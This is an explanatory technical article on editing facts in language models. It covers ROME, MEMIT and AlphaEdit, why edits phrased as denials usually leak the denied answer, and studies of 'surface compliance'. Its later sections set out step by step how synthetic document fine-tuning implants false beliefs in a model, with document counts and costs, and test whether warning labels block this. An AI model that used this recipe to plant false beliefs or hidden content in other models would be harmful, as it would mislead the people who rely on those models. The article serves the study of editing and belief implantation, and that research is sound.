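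Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. Every edit made the new answer more probable than the old one, and this held for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For neighbouring subjects, the correct answer was more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. After one edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine.

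The edits work in only one direction. A change stored under Velmora's key does not directly affect the prompt "Tarsk is the capital of", because Velmora has not yet appeared, so the model may well complete the prompt with "Velmora".

A programming error partly explains some early reports of ROME damaging models. The formula uses $k_*$ in four places, but Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Rebuilding ROME* that the released code used the averaged key in two of them and an unaveraged key in the other two. This mismatch could leave a model repeating one word after a single edit. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, the combined score was 57.5 with the original code and 80.2 with the corrected code.

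### Writing thousands of facts

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to large batches. They put the keys of all the new facts into a matrix $K_1$ and the outputs they want into $M_1$. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, the main difference lies in how strictly the two methods insist on the new facts. ROME requires the new output to be exactly right, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together. The resulting change to the matrix is

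$$\Delta = RK_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - WK_1$$

$R$ holds the differences between the target outputs and the old matrix's outputs. $C_0$ serves the same purpose as $C$ but is multiplied by a constant that the developer chooses. A larger constant protects old facts more. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, MEMIT changes the output for $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, halfway to the target. With $C_0$ equal to a tenth of the identity, the output becomes about $(1, 1.8)$.

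MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8, again at the subject's last token. It first uses a search like the one for $v_*$ to find the hidden state after layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. Then it edits the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After each edit MEMIT recomputes the hidden states, because a change to one layer alters the input to the next. After MEMIT wrote 10,000 real facts into GPT-J, the model gave the right answer to 96.7% of the edit prompts, compared with 21.0% after 10,000 ROME edits in a row.

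AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), is a modification of MEMIT that tries to avoid trading old facts against new ones. It collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and computes a projection matrix $P$. Multiplying a change by $P$ removes any part of it that would affect those keys, so that

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The remaining changes lie in the null space of $K_0$. Suppose that $(0.6, 0.8)$ is the key of a fact to protect. The ROME edit above would change the output for that key by $0.6 \times (0,2) = (0, 1.2)$. AlphaEdit would write only along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to the key, so the output would stay the same. In practice, AlphaEdit approximates the null space by including directions along which the sampled keys have almost no component, which it identifies by eigenvalues below 0.01.

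After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Its locality was 67.9%, better than MEMIT's 51.6% but well below the unedited model's 89.5%. That drop is consistent with the mathematics, which covers only the sampled keys, because the locality test uses others. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores on the original models. They also found that performance declined after about 5,000 edits and that the method's advantage was inconsistent on newer models.

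### Why "is" and "is not" share a key

All three methods take the key at the subject's last token, at position $S$. Before the first layer, the hidden state there depends only on the token and its position. In each layer, attention adds information only from positions 1 to $S$, and the feed-forward network uses only the hidden state at $S$. So at every layer, the hidden state at $S$, and therefore the key, depends only on the words up to and including the subject.

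"The capital of Velmora is" and "The capital of Velmora is not" are identical up to "Velmora". Their keys at that token must be identical too:

$$k(\text{The capital of Velmora is not}) = k(\text{The capital of Velmora is})$$

An edited matrix returns one output for each key, so it adds the same vector to the hidden state at "Velmora" with or without a later "not". It therefore cannot store separate values for a claim and its denial.

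This applies both when the developer makes the edit and when a user asks a question. Suppose the developer edits the model with the prompt "The capital of Velmora is not" and the target "Tarsk". ROME computes $k_*$ from texts that end with "Velmora", so the key is the same as for any other edit about Velmora. $W$ and $C$ are also the same. The "not" affects the calculation only through the prompt $p$, which ROME uses to search for $v_*$.

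*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) similarly describes the key as encoding the entity and the value as encoding the relation and object. Fang and colleagues describe the key as encoding the relation too, but in a left-to-right model it can encode only the relation words that come before the subject, such as "The capital of".

Neither MEMIT nor AlphaEdit solves the problem of the shared key. If a developer asked MEMIT to write "Tarsk" after "The capital of Velmora is not" and "Ostrel" after "The capital of Velmora is", MEMIT would have two target outputs for one key. Least squares would pull the result towards their average, which might produce neither answer. If a developer used AlphaEdit to protect the model's response to "is" while editing its response to "is not", protecting the key would also block the edit, because $Pk_*$ would be zero. A better approach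 would be to search for a single $v_*$ that gives the right answer in both sentences, which is algebraically possible.

The same limitation causes problems with ordinary edits. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit that makes the footballer Marco Reus a citizen of Britain and also changes the model's answers about his wife and other relationships to things associated with Britain. The paper attributes this to editing at the subject, before the model has processed the words that specify the relation. Its own method edits at the last token of the relation instead, and it scored over 30% better at leaving the subject's other facts unchanged. The key at that position can reflect "not", since the model has already processed it. But different subjects with the same relation are harder to tell apart there, so the method needs an added constraint to keep the edit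 to one subject. Most editing methods still anchor their edits to the subject, according to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), which lists sensitivity to relation and context as future work.

The derivation doesn't cover a "not" that comes before the subject. In "It is not true that the capital of Velmora is Tarsk", the hidden state at "Velmora" can reflect the negation, so the key may differ somewhat from $k_*$. But ROME uses random openings to make the edit take effect whatever precedes the name, which makes an earlier "not" less likely to block it.

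It also fails for models that don't read from left to right. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, studied masked diffusion models, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides. In these models, the first attention layer brings the wording of the relation into the subject's hidden state. When the researchers let the subject's tokens attend only to the relation words, the layer kept 84% of its effect on recall. Words after the subject can therefore change the key, and in principle a "not" there could too.

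### What later layers can do with "not"

The model can still answer the two sentences differently, even though they share a key. The edit changes the hidden state at "Velmora", but the model predicts the next word at the end of the prompt, after "is" or "is not". By then, later layers have access to both the edited vector and the "not", and may combine them.

These layers do play a large part in ordinary edits. Cao and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B before and after successful edits by ROME, MEMIT and other methods, and measured how much each layer contributed to the probability of each answer. Attention in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the increase in the new answer's probability, while attention and feed-forward networks together lowered the old answer's probability. Those edits replaced one object with another, so they don't show how the same layers process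 a "not".

A toy model shows why the outcome is open. Suppose that the edit can change two numbers in the output at "Velmora". The first, $a$, raises the score of "Tarsk" in any sentence about the capital, and the second, $b$, raises it only when "not" follows. Before the edit, "Tarsk" has a score of 3 after "is" and 0 after "is not". The model outputs "Tarsk" if its score is above 2, and another word otherwise. After the edit the scores are

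$$\text{after "is": } 3 + a \qquad\qquad \text{after "is not": } a + b$$

The developer edits with "The capital of Velmora is not Tarsk", and the search must raise the score after "is not" to 4. Any $a$ and $b$ that add up to 4 will do.

| $a$ | $b$ | Score after "is not" | Score after "is" | Answer to "The capital of Velmora is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 7 | Tarsk |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Tarsk |
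| 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Tarsk |
| −4 | 8 | 4 | −1 | another word |

All four edits have perfect efficacy, but only the last removes the old answer. After the third, the model responds correctly to "not" but still names Tarsk as the capital, because nothing in the edit required that answer to change. The second edit is the smallest change that meets the target, and it makes the leak stronger than before. ROME's search probably favours small changes too, because it applies a mild penalty to large vectors and runs for at most 20 steps. A real value vector has far more than two entries, and later layers don't combine them so neatly, so the table can't be used to predict what an actual edit will do.

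The second term of ROME's loss doesn't settle this either, because it only constrains continuations of "Velmora is a". In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues suspected that such edits mainly tie the subject to the target word. Their edited models often produced the target with or without the "not". A loss that also penalised "Tarsk" after "The capital of Velmora is" would rule out the first three rows.

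### Editing a verdict instead of a word

A developer can avoid making "Tarsk" the target by using the whole statement "The capital of Velmora is Tarsk" as the prompt and "False" as the target. The edit then makes "False" more likely to follow the statement.

*Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) used MEMIT in this way to correct judgments about everyday plausibility. The statements included "Soil absorbs oil", which is true, and "Furnishings make noise", which the researchers counted as false. They used GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, which are very small by current standards, so the figures are of historical interest. Without extra training, GPT-2 XL judged about 51% of the statements correctly, barely above chance, and causal tracing found no clear pattern. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the models to output "True" or "False" before editing the remaining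 mistakes.

Whether a statement is true or false depends on the whole statement, so they tried taking the key at the last token of the subject, the verb or the object. When the model reaches the object, it has already processed all the earlier words. The key at "Tarsk" can therefore differ between "The capital of Velmora is Tarsk" and "The capital of Velmora is not Tarsk", but the key at "Velmora" can't, because "not" comes after it.

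On one of the two datasets, editing GPT-2 XL at the verb corrected 88% of the wrong verdicts but made 7% of the right ones wrong. Editing at the object worked best on the other dataset, where it corrected 77% and made 8% wrong. Further fine-tuning did worse on the first dataset. One version corrected only 51% of the wrong verdicts. Another, which used a fixed number of passes through the data, corrected 99% but made 55% of the right ones wrong.

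Their follow-up tests fit the shared-key argument. After edits at the subject, the researchers checked related statements whose verdicts should have stayed the same. When they changed the subject, 81% of the verdicts held, but when they kept the subject and changed the object, only 64% did. On the second dataset, the figures were 87% and 71%. In the Velmora example, an edit at the subject that makes the model reject Tarsk as the capital might also make it reject Ostrel.

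Editing a model's verdict on a statement also may not change its other answers. The model could call the statement about Tarsk false and still answer "Tarsk" when asked for the capital, since the edit never used that question. Gupta and colleagues found that corrections often failed to carry over even to other true/false judgments. After edits at the subject on the first dataset, GPT-2 XL judged 48% of paraphrases correctly, up from 34% before editing. On statements giving the reasons behind a verdict, such as "Legs are needed to kick ball", it improved only from 31% to 36%. Some of the paraphrases, which GPT-3 wrote, were questionable. For example, a model was marked wrong if it accepted "Furniture can be noisy".

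## What do models say after being edited with a denial?

Models edited with a denial usually affirm what the edit denied. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues edited models with sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", then prompted them with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". The edited models tended to write "English", although the dataset lists the correct answer, "French", as the output before the edit.

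In the Velmora example, the model is wrong before the edit, so if it still outputs "Tarsk" afterwards, the old mistake may have survived. In the Darrieux example, the denial is true and the model's original answer, "French", is already consistent with it. The nearest equivalent would be to take a model that correctly answers "Ostrel", edit it with "The capital of Velmora is not Grenholm", and find that it now answers "Grenholm". If an edit can create an answer the model never gave before, the same kind of edit seems unlikely to remove an answer the model already gives.

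### Four combinations of edit and test

Liu and colleagues tested nine locate-then-edit methods: MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT, EMMET, PMET, PRUNE, AdaEdit, NAMET and MEMIT-LTI. They used each method to make 2,000 edits per dataset, in successive batches of 100, to two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also gave the other methods AlphaEdit's technique of adding earlier edits to the facts that later batches must preserve. If anything, this should have helped those methods.

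The experiments used four datasets. Multi-CounterFact and Wiki-CounterFact supply false objects for real subjects, such as the BBC as the employer of the astronomer Carl Sagan. ZsRE consists of questions, such as which university someone attended. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) explains that MQuAKE tests whether a change carries over to related facts. For example, if Keir Starmer replaces Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the prime minister's spouse changes too. Liu and colleagues used simple facts from MQuAKE, such as the name of Kanye West's child.

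They wrote an affirmative and a negated version of every edit and every test prompt, which gives four combinations. For each combination, they counted how often the model's output exactly matched the edit target ("English" in the Darrieux example). The table gives the percentages for MEMIT.

| Model and dataset | Edit "is not", test "is" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" |
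|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Multi-CounterFact | 81.5 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 69.4 |
| Llama, ZsRE | 83.5 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 87.0 |
| Llama, MQuAKE | 79.0 | 95.6 | 96.7 | 60.0 |
| Llama, Wiki-CounterFact | 43.6 | 73.7 | 77.5 | 6.2 |
| Qwen, Multi-CounterFact | 74.4 | 84.9 | 93.4 | 72.2 |
| Qwen, ZsRE | 90.8 | 92.8 | 96.5 | 88.5 |
| Qwen, MQuAKE | 43.9 | 43.0 | 69.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen, Wiki-CounterFact | 39.4 | 43.6 | 58.0 | 14.8 |

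The first column of figures shows the leaks, cases where the model gave the denied word as its answer. Llama did this about four times out of five on three of the datasets and more than two times out of five on the fourth. The second column shows that most of the edits to Llama worked in the narrow sense that the model could complete the denial. A developer who checked only that column would report a 97.8% success rate on Multi-CounterFact.

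The choice of method made little difference on Llama. Across all nine methods, the leak rate ran from 76% to 86% on Multi-CounterFact, from 82% to 92% on ZsRE, from 67% to 82% on MQuAKE and from 34% to 56% on Wiki-CounterFact. Qwen's results varied more, partly because many edits failed. EMMET leaked in only 4.0% of Wiki-CounterFact cases on Qwen, but this is weak evidence that the method works, because the model could complete the denial in only 14.1% of cases.

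Comparing the first two columns accounts for failed edits. On Llama, MEMIT's leak rate is about three-fifths of the rate at which the model completed the denial for Wiki-CounterFact, and more than four-fifths for the other datasets. Oddly, Qwen on MQuAKE produced the denied word slightly more often after "is" than after "is not", even though the edit had used only "is not".

Liu and colleagues combine the four columns into a single score by averaging four differences between right and wrong wordings. This score overstates how well the method handles denials. MEMIT scores 50.7 points on Wiki-CounterFact with Llama, but the difference between completing a denial and leaking, which is the one that matters here, is only 30.1.

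### When "not" does change the answer

The researchers conclude from these results that "is" and "is not" have little influence, whether they appear in the edit or in the test. That is too strong for Wiki-CounterFact, where an edited model can evidently respond to a "not" in the prompt. After an affirmative edit with MEMIT, Llama gave the edit target in 77.5% of the affirmative tests but in only 6.2% of the negated ones, and no method exceeded 8.2% on the negated tests. (The paper's text describes the errors on this dataset as usually higher than on the others, but its tables show them lower.)

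The result is much weaker when the edit itself contains the "not". With the same dataset, model and method, denials still leaked in 43.6% of cases. On Llama, denials also leaked into affirmative tests more often than affirmative edits caused errors in negated tests on Multi-CounterFact and MQuAKE, but slightly less often on ZsRE.

Ordinary grammar may explain some of this. After "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", the name of a language is the natural next word. After "is not", a sentence can easily continue with "known", "the" or "only". An affirmative edit only has to make "English" the most probable next word after "is", and the same increase in probability may be too small to do so after "is not". An edit with a denial has to make "English" the most probable next word after "is not", and an increase that large will often be more than enough after "is". ZsRE fits this explanation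 because its prompts are questions, and the natural answer to which university a person did not attend is the name of a university, just as it would be without the "not". On Qwen, however, the pattern is weak or absent outside Wiki-CounterFact, so grammar can't be the whole explanation.

The 6.2% also looks less reassuring under the more lenient scoring, which compares the probabilities of the edit target and the old object. After affirmative edits, Llama still gave the edit target the higher probability in 80.3% of the negated Wiki-CounterFact tests. So it ranked the two candidates the wrong way round most of the time, but generally wrote something else. After edits with denials, the edit target had the higher probability in 88.7% of the affirmative tests, not far below the 93.8% on Multi-CounterFact. A long name like "British Broadcasting Corporation" is also harder to match exactly than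 "English", which may be another reason why scores on Wiki-CounterFact are lower throughout.

### Would unedited models have given the same answers?

Liu and colleagues give no scores for unedited models in these tests, so some of the leaks could be answers the models already gave before editing. This is a real possibility for MQuAKE, since one of the paper's examples correctly gives "North West" as the name of Kanye West's child. A model that gave this answer before the edit and was unaffected by it would still count as leaking.

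For the two CounterFact datasets, this is much less likely. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models before and after editing them with false facts. Before editing, Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the Llama model above, scored only 6.0% on producing the new fact and 8.5% on paraphrases. An 81.5% leak rate on similar material must therefore come mostly from the edits. ZsRE gives no old answers to compare with, but *SUIT* (2025), which introduces another editing method, reports that unedited models rarely produce the answers ZsRE lists.

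The errors in the table's last column are harder to attribute, because unedited models also sometimes repeat an answer after "not". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) links this repetition to how confident the models were in the answer. An edit that makes a model very confident of "English" could therefore cause the same errors without doing anything specific to negation.

### Is the edit a shortcut?

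Liu and colleagues explain the leaks by comparing knowledge editing with adversarial attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier label a photograph of a panda "gibbon" by adding faint noise that means nothing to a human viewer. The noise exploits a shortcut in the network without making the picture any more like a gibbon. An edit also aims to change an output with as small a change as possible, but to weights instead of pixels. The researchers regard the suspected link between the subject and the target word ("Darrieux" and "English") as intrinsic to locate-then-edit methods, because these methods search for the most effective place to force out one word, and that search doesn't require learning when the word would be wrong.

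Ye and colleagues found good evidence for a link of this kind using EVOKE, a collection of tests from *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024). A typical edit replaces Bill Gates with Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft. One test then asks a different question about Microsoft, to which Steve Jobs can't be the answer. Another asks who founded a different company. A model that had learned only the intended fact would pass both tests.

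After MEMIT edits, the models preferred the edit target to the correct answer in 70% to 75% of questions about the same subject, compared with 2.2% for unedited Llama. For questions about other subjects, the rate was 18% to 21% after editing, compared with 10.4% for unedited Llama. The effect of an edit therefore depends mostly on the subject's name and little on the rest of the question. If the words "founded by" don't keep an edit from affecting unrelated facts about Microsoft, it isn't surprising that "not" often doesn't keep the models from answering "English".

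*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) suggests how this might happen inside the model. Edited models pay too much attention to some parts of a prompt, and the paper calls this "overattention" the core mechanism that makes editing work, whereas earlier researchers had treated it as an unwanted side effect. A single mask, shared across many facts, removes the excess attention, and ROME's success rate dropped when edits were made with the mask switched on. If the edit depends on the later layers attending too strongly to the subject, those layers may also give too little weight to a "not" that comes after it. This last point is an inference, since the mask experiments concern how edits work in general.

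None of this makes the leak inevitable, though. Part of it follows from what the developer asked the method to do. Ye and colleagues make the general point with a result about how language models fit data. Let $p$ be the distribution of texts that the edit is meant to teach and $P_{\theta'}$ the edited model's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,P_{\theta'}) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{P_{\theta'}(x)}$$

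A text with $p(x) = 0$ adds nothing to this sum. If a prompt never occurs in the edit data, every text that begins with it has $p(x) = 0$, so even a perfect fit doesn't restrict how the model continues that prompt. Many models therefore fit the edit equally well, and which one the developer gets depends on details of the method.

With a denial, the edit restricts the model even less than this suggests. In "The capital of Velmora is not Tarsk", the words "The capital of Velmora is" are followed by "not", so a model that fitted the whole sentence perfectly would continue with "not". But ROME and MEMIT take everything before the target as given and optimize only the probability of "Tarsk". Unlike ordinary fine-tuning on the sentence, the edit does not even raise the probability of "not" after "is". The wordings with and without "not" also share a key, as the derivation for ROME showed, so the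 edit promotes "Tarsk" at the one place where the method can't distinguish them.

So the loss alone could produce high leak rates, without any shortcut. The two explanations could both be true, but they matter for the remedy. If the problem is intrinsic to locate-then-edit methods, developers need another kind of method, but if the loss causes it, a different loss might be enough.

The work of Ye and colleagues also counts against the word "intrinsic". Most locate-then-edit methods search for the new vector with a learning rate of 0.5, so the search takes very large steps. The vector often becomes far longer than the ones the model normally uses, and the usual remedy, a cap on its length, still leaves it outside the normal range. When the researchers lowered the learning rate to 0.01, the vectors came back into that range. With this change, MEMIT beat MEMIT-LTI on every measure in their comparison,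 even though MEMIT-LTI adds three constraints to reduce overfitting. Their edits were affirmative, so the result doesn't show that a lower learning rate would prevent leaks after denials. But if one inherited setting affects how tightly a subject gets linked to a word so strongly, at least some of what Liu and colleagues observed could depend on it too.

The number of edits may also be a cause. Every figure in the table comes from a model that had undergone 2,000 edits, and large numbers of edits can damage a model, so a single denial might have worked better. But damage seems unlikely to be the main cause, because a damaged model would probably make many kinds of mistakes, whereas these models kept producing the particular word from each subject's own denial. Single edits may be unreliable too. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found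 that editing consistently made models more uncertain, and argues that current tests substantially overestimate how reliable even single edits are.

### What about ROME?

ROME is not one of the nine methods, so the leak rates above don't cover it, but it probably has similar problems because it shares MEMIT's basic design. Ye and colleagues included ROME in their tests of affirmative edits, where it confined edits to the intended fact somewhat better than MEMIT but still poorly. After ROME edits, Llama preferred the edit target in 57.4% of questions on other facts about the same subject, compared with 72.9% after MEMIT edits. ROME's figures were 50.9% on Mistral-7B and 67.3% on Qwen3.5-9B.

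Fine-tuning on the edits did worse than either. On Llama, the fine-tuned model preferred the edit target in 88.2% of questions about the same subject and 92.2% of questions about different subjects, so it was repeating the target more or less regardless of the question. This kind of fine-tuning, a standard comparison in editing research, is very different from training on hundreds of varied documents, but it does show that the problem isn't limited to ROME and MEMIT.

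There is older evidence that ROME ties an edit closely to particular words. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, questioned the idea that editing methods find and change stored knowledge. They proposed two new tests for an edited fact and applied them to ROME on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B:

- Symmetry reverses the fact. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should no longer call Ottawa the capital of Canada when the sentence starts with "Ottawa".
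- Synonymy replaces a word with one that means the same. If an edit tells the model to see a lawyer about a toothache, it should give the same bad advice about tooth pain.

ROME succeeded on 96% to 100% of the edits as originally worded, but did much worse on both new tests. After the edit about Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed a sentence starting with "Ottawa" as a statement about the capital of Canada. After the edit about toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia", the medical term.

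The symmetry test is slightly unfair. Niu and colleagues also show the edited model completing "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", as if it were a failure. That completion is correct either way, because making Rome the capital of Canada doesn't stop it from being the capital of Italy. The sentence about Ottawa is stronger evidence.

These tests didn't involve denials, but they complement the pattern in the Microsoft questions. Niu and colleagues' edit stopped working when they replaced the subject "toothache" with "tooth pain", which means the same thing. Liu and colleagues kept the subject but changed "is not" to "is", and the edit usually still worked even though the meaning was reversed. ROME's edits behaved this way even with grammar. An edit that made GPT-2 XL write "is" after "The authors near the taxi drivers" also affected a similar sentence about the authors near the dancers,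 but not sentences about pilots. A developer who wants a denial to hold therefore gets an edit that misses sentences it should affect and changes others it shouldn't.

### Asking for a verdict instead

All the figures so far come from completions, where the denied word is one of the possible outputs. In the true/false test by Liu and colleagues, models with affirmative edits were usually far less accurate at judging the edited statements than at completing them.

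Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, call a similar gap "surface compliance". They found that editing methods can score well because models mimic the target outputs, even though the edit hasn't overwritten the underlying beliefs. The true/false results look like an example of this, but they are weaker evidence than the completions, partly because every statement had the same correct answer.

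One reason is how the researchers calculated accuracy. They left out statements that the model had called true both before and after the edit, and those on which it had given no verdict before the edit. This makes sense if the aim is to measure change, since the edit didn't produce a verdict of "true" that the model already gave. But every statement removed for being called true both times would have counted as correct, while statements that the model called false both times stayed in. Suppose a model calls 50 of 100 statements true after editing, and had called 20 of those true before. Its accuracy is 50% on the full set, but under the rule it gets 30 right out of 80, or 37.5%. The reported figure is therefore lower than the share of all statements that the model calls true after editing.

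The results also depend heavily on the model. On Multi-CounterFact, MEMIT's accuracy was 64.6% on Llama but only 37.3% on Qwen, although its efficacy was similar (98.2% and 93.4%). This sort of difference would arise if Qwen were generally less likely to answer "true". The most suspicious result is EMMET's on MQuAKE. Qwen produced the edit target only 38.2% of the time but accepted 74.1% of the statements, while every other method scored between 12% and 17% on the same statements. It seems more likely that the edits made Qwen answer "true" more often in general than that EMMET is better at changing its answers.

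Edited models may behave differently in conversation. Ye and colleagues asked edited models two-step questions in the normal chat format, such as one about the founder's birthplace after an edit to the founder's name. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded the replies for consistency with the edited fact. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 after ROME edits, compared with 6.4 before editing. Most replies got either full marks (56.7%) or none (24.2%). Llama scored 52.0 after MEMIT edits. The same models had done badly on EVOKE's completion tests, so completions can make an edited fact look more isolated than it is.

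This helps someone who wants to install a fact, but it could be a problem for someone who edits with a denial. If the edit has in practice taught the model "English", a chat model that is good at combining facts might recommend English-language interviews from Darrieux's childhood. Liu and colleagues' tests wouldn't detect this, because they count the denied word only where it appears directly as the answer.

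### Using "not" to teach something true

The editing experiment in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) aimed instead to make models better at judging sentences that contain "not". The researchers took texts from existing tests of whether a model can spot false or unsupported statements (hallucinations) and added a "not" that reversed the correct verdict. For example, an answer naming Michael Sheen as a star of the film *The Messenger* was wrong, so the negated version, "The Messenger did not star Michael Sheen", is right. The dataset has 1,950 pairs of original and negated texts.

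The models did worse on the negated versions. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77% to 55% on question answering, from 78% to 45% on dialogue and from 66% to 52% on summaries, where random guessing would score 50%. Most of the loss came from calling true sentences false. Over the three tasks combined, the number of acceptable texts Llama labelled correctly fell from 443 to 186, while the number of hallucinations it labelled correctly rose slightly, from 398 to 422. True/false tests of denials could have the same problem, because a model might reject "The capital of Velmora is not Tarsk" just because the sentence contains a "not".

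Seo and colleagues then used AlphaEdit to write negated facts into Llama-3-8B. One set came from 1,000 factual statements in the data for ROME. The other came from background information supplied with the test questions, with up to 1,000 facts for each dataset. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the facts in negated form with identical meaning. For example, "The Secret Life of Bees belongs to Teen drama" became a statement that it "does not belong to any genre other than Teen drama".

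These edits contain the word "not", but they don't deny the original sentences. The edited sentence about *The Secret Life of Bees* still places it in the teen drama genre, so a model that ignored the "not" and linked the title with teen drama would still be correct. The experiment therefore avoids the main danger of editing with a denial, which is that the same mistake produces a falsehood, as in the Darrieux example.

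Edits from the ROME data still improved Llama's judgments of negated text only slightly. They did little damage to its judgments of affirmative text overall, but those judgments got worse on one dataset, a set of sentences from machine-written biographies. The researchers concluded that editing had not solved the problem. They left the ROME and MEMIT editing methods out of the experiment because both had seriously damaged performance on affirmative text.

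In the question-answering task, the prompt also includes the relevant background information. The prompt alone can therefore show that Michael Sheen is missing from the cast of *The Messenger*, regardless of how the edit changed the model's weights. A developer who has edited a model to deny that Tarsk is the capital needs it to answer correctly without that information.

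## Do models disbelieve documents labelled as false?

Usually they don't. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on tens of thousands of documents that each opened with a warning that the text was false, and the model still mostly came to treat the false claims as true. The warnings made a clear difference only for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

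A denial used for an edit is one short sentence, with the "not" close to the word it negates. A labelled document has a much plainer warning, but it appears only once, before hundreds of words of text that presents the claim as true.

The models in these experiments give the correct answer before training. In the Velmora example, the model would first correctly name Ostrel as the capital. A developer would then train it on travel guides that treat Grenholm as the capital but are labelled as false. If the label works, the model should still answer "Ostrel".

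### How researchers write the documents

The documents come from synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which researchers normally use to make a model treat a claim as true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the steps, and Slocum and colleagues largely follow them. For Grenholm, they would be:

1. Write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim holds. It would explain when the government moved to Grenholm, who designed the new parliament and what became of the old ministries in Ostrel.
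2. Condense the description into a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, have a language model list types of documents that might mention it, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
4. Have the model turn each type into specific ideas, such as a newspaper article about rising rents in Grenholm's embassy quarter.
5. Have it write several documents for each idea.
6. Have it criticise and revise every document.

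Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step increased belief substantially. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed this, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues also found that one round of revision helped, but a second left belief unchanged or slightly weaker.

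They also tested which qualities of a document affect belief. They started with poor documents that contradicted the universe context, referred to the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had a model revise them with a different goal each time. Belief rose substantially when the documents became more consistent or stated the claim more directly. Making them more realistic had much less effect, and changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them made little difference.

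### How the training works

A standard run uses 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. Generating them with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, costs about $80 per claim. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document and leave it out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn to write it. They also mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Without the tag and the web pages, the model brings up the claim where it doesn't belong. One claim was that a US advisory committee had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model trained on that claim mentioned Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy.

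The training itself uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to a weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$. Slocum and colleagues usually set the rank $r$ to 64. For a matrix with 8,000 rows and columns, LoRA then trains about 1 million numbers instead of 64 million. A ROME edit has the same form with $r = 1$. ROME calculates its correction for one chosen place, while LoRA finds $B$ and $A$ by ordinary training on the next-token loss. Rank-1 LoRA could also implant claims, but it needed ten passes through the documents instead of one.

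Models usually start to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The least plausible claims need more documents, and more varied ones. One such claim was that most programmers who review code skip any section marked "ignore below". When the researchers cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 but kept the amount of training the same, the belief rate for this claim on open questions fell from 80% to 50%.

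Apollo Research (2026) adapted the recipe in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, using about 9,600 documents averaging 2,100 tokens, nearly the same total number of tokens. Its models could often recall an implanted fact when asked but didn't act on it in other tasks, so the team dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages. Fine-tuning chat models on so much non-chat text also made some of them trail off into random text instead of ending their answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did this in 2% to 10% of cases. The documents can also become repetitive. At one point, the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in the team's data.

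### Putting a warning on every document

Slocum and colleagues tested labels on three kinds of claims. Egregious claims, such as New Zealand having a third main island, contradict basic knowledge. Subtle claims, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air, sound plausible but are technically wrong. The rest are false accounts of recent events covered in the model's training data. In one, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022. Voters actually chose to keep them.

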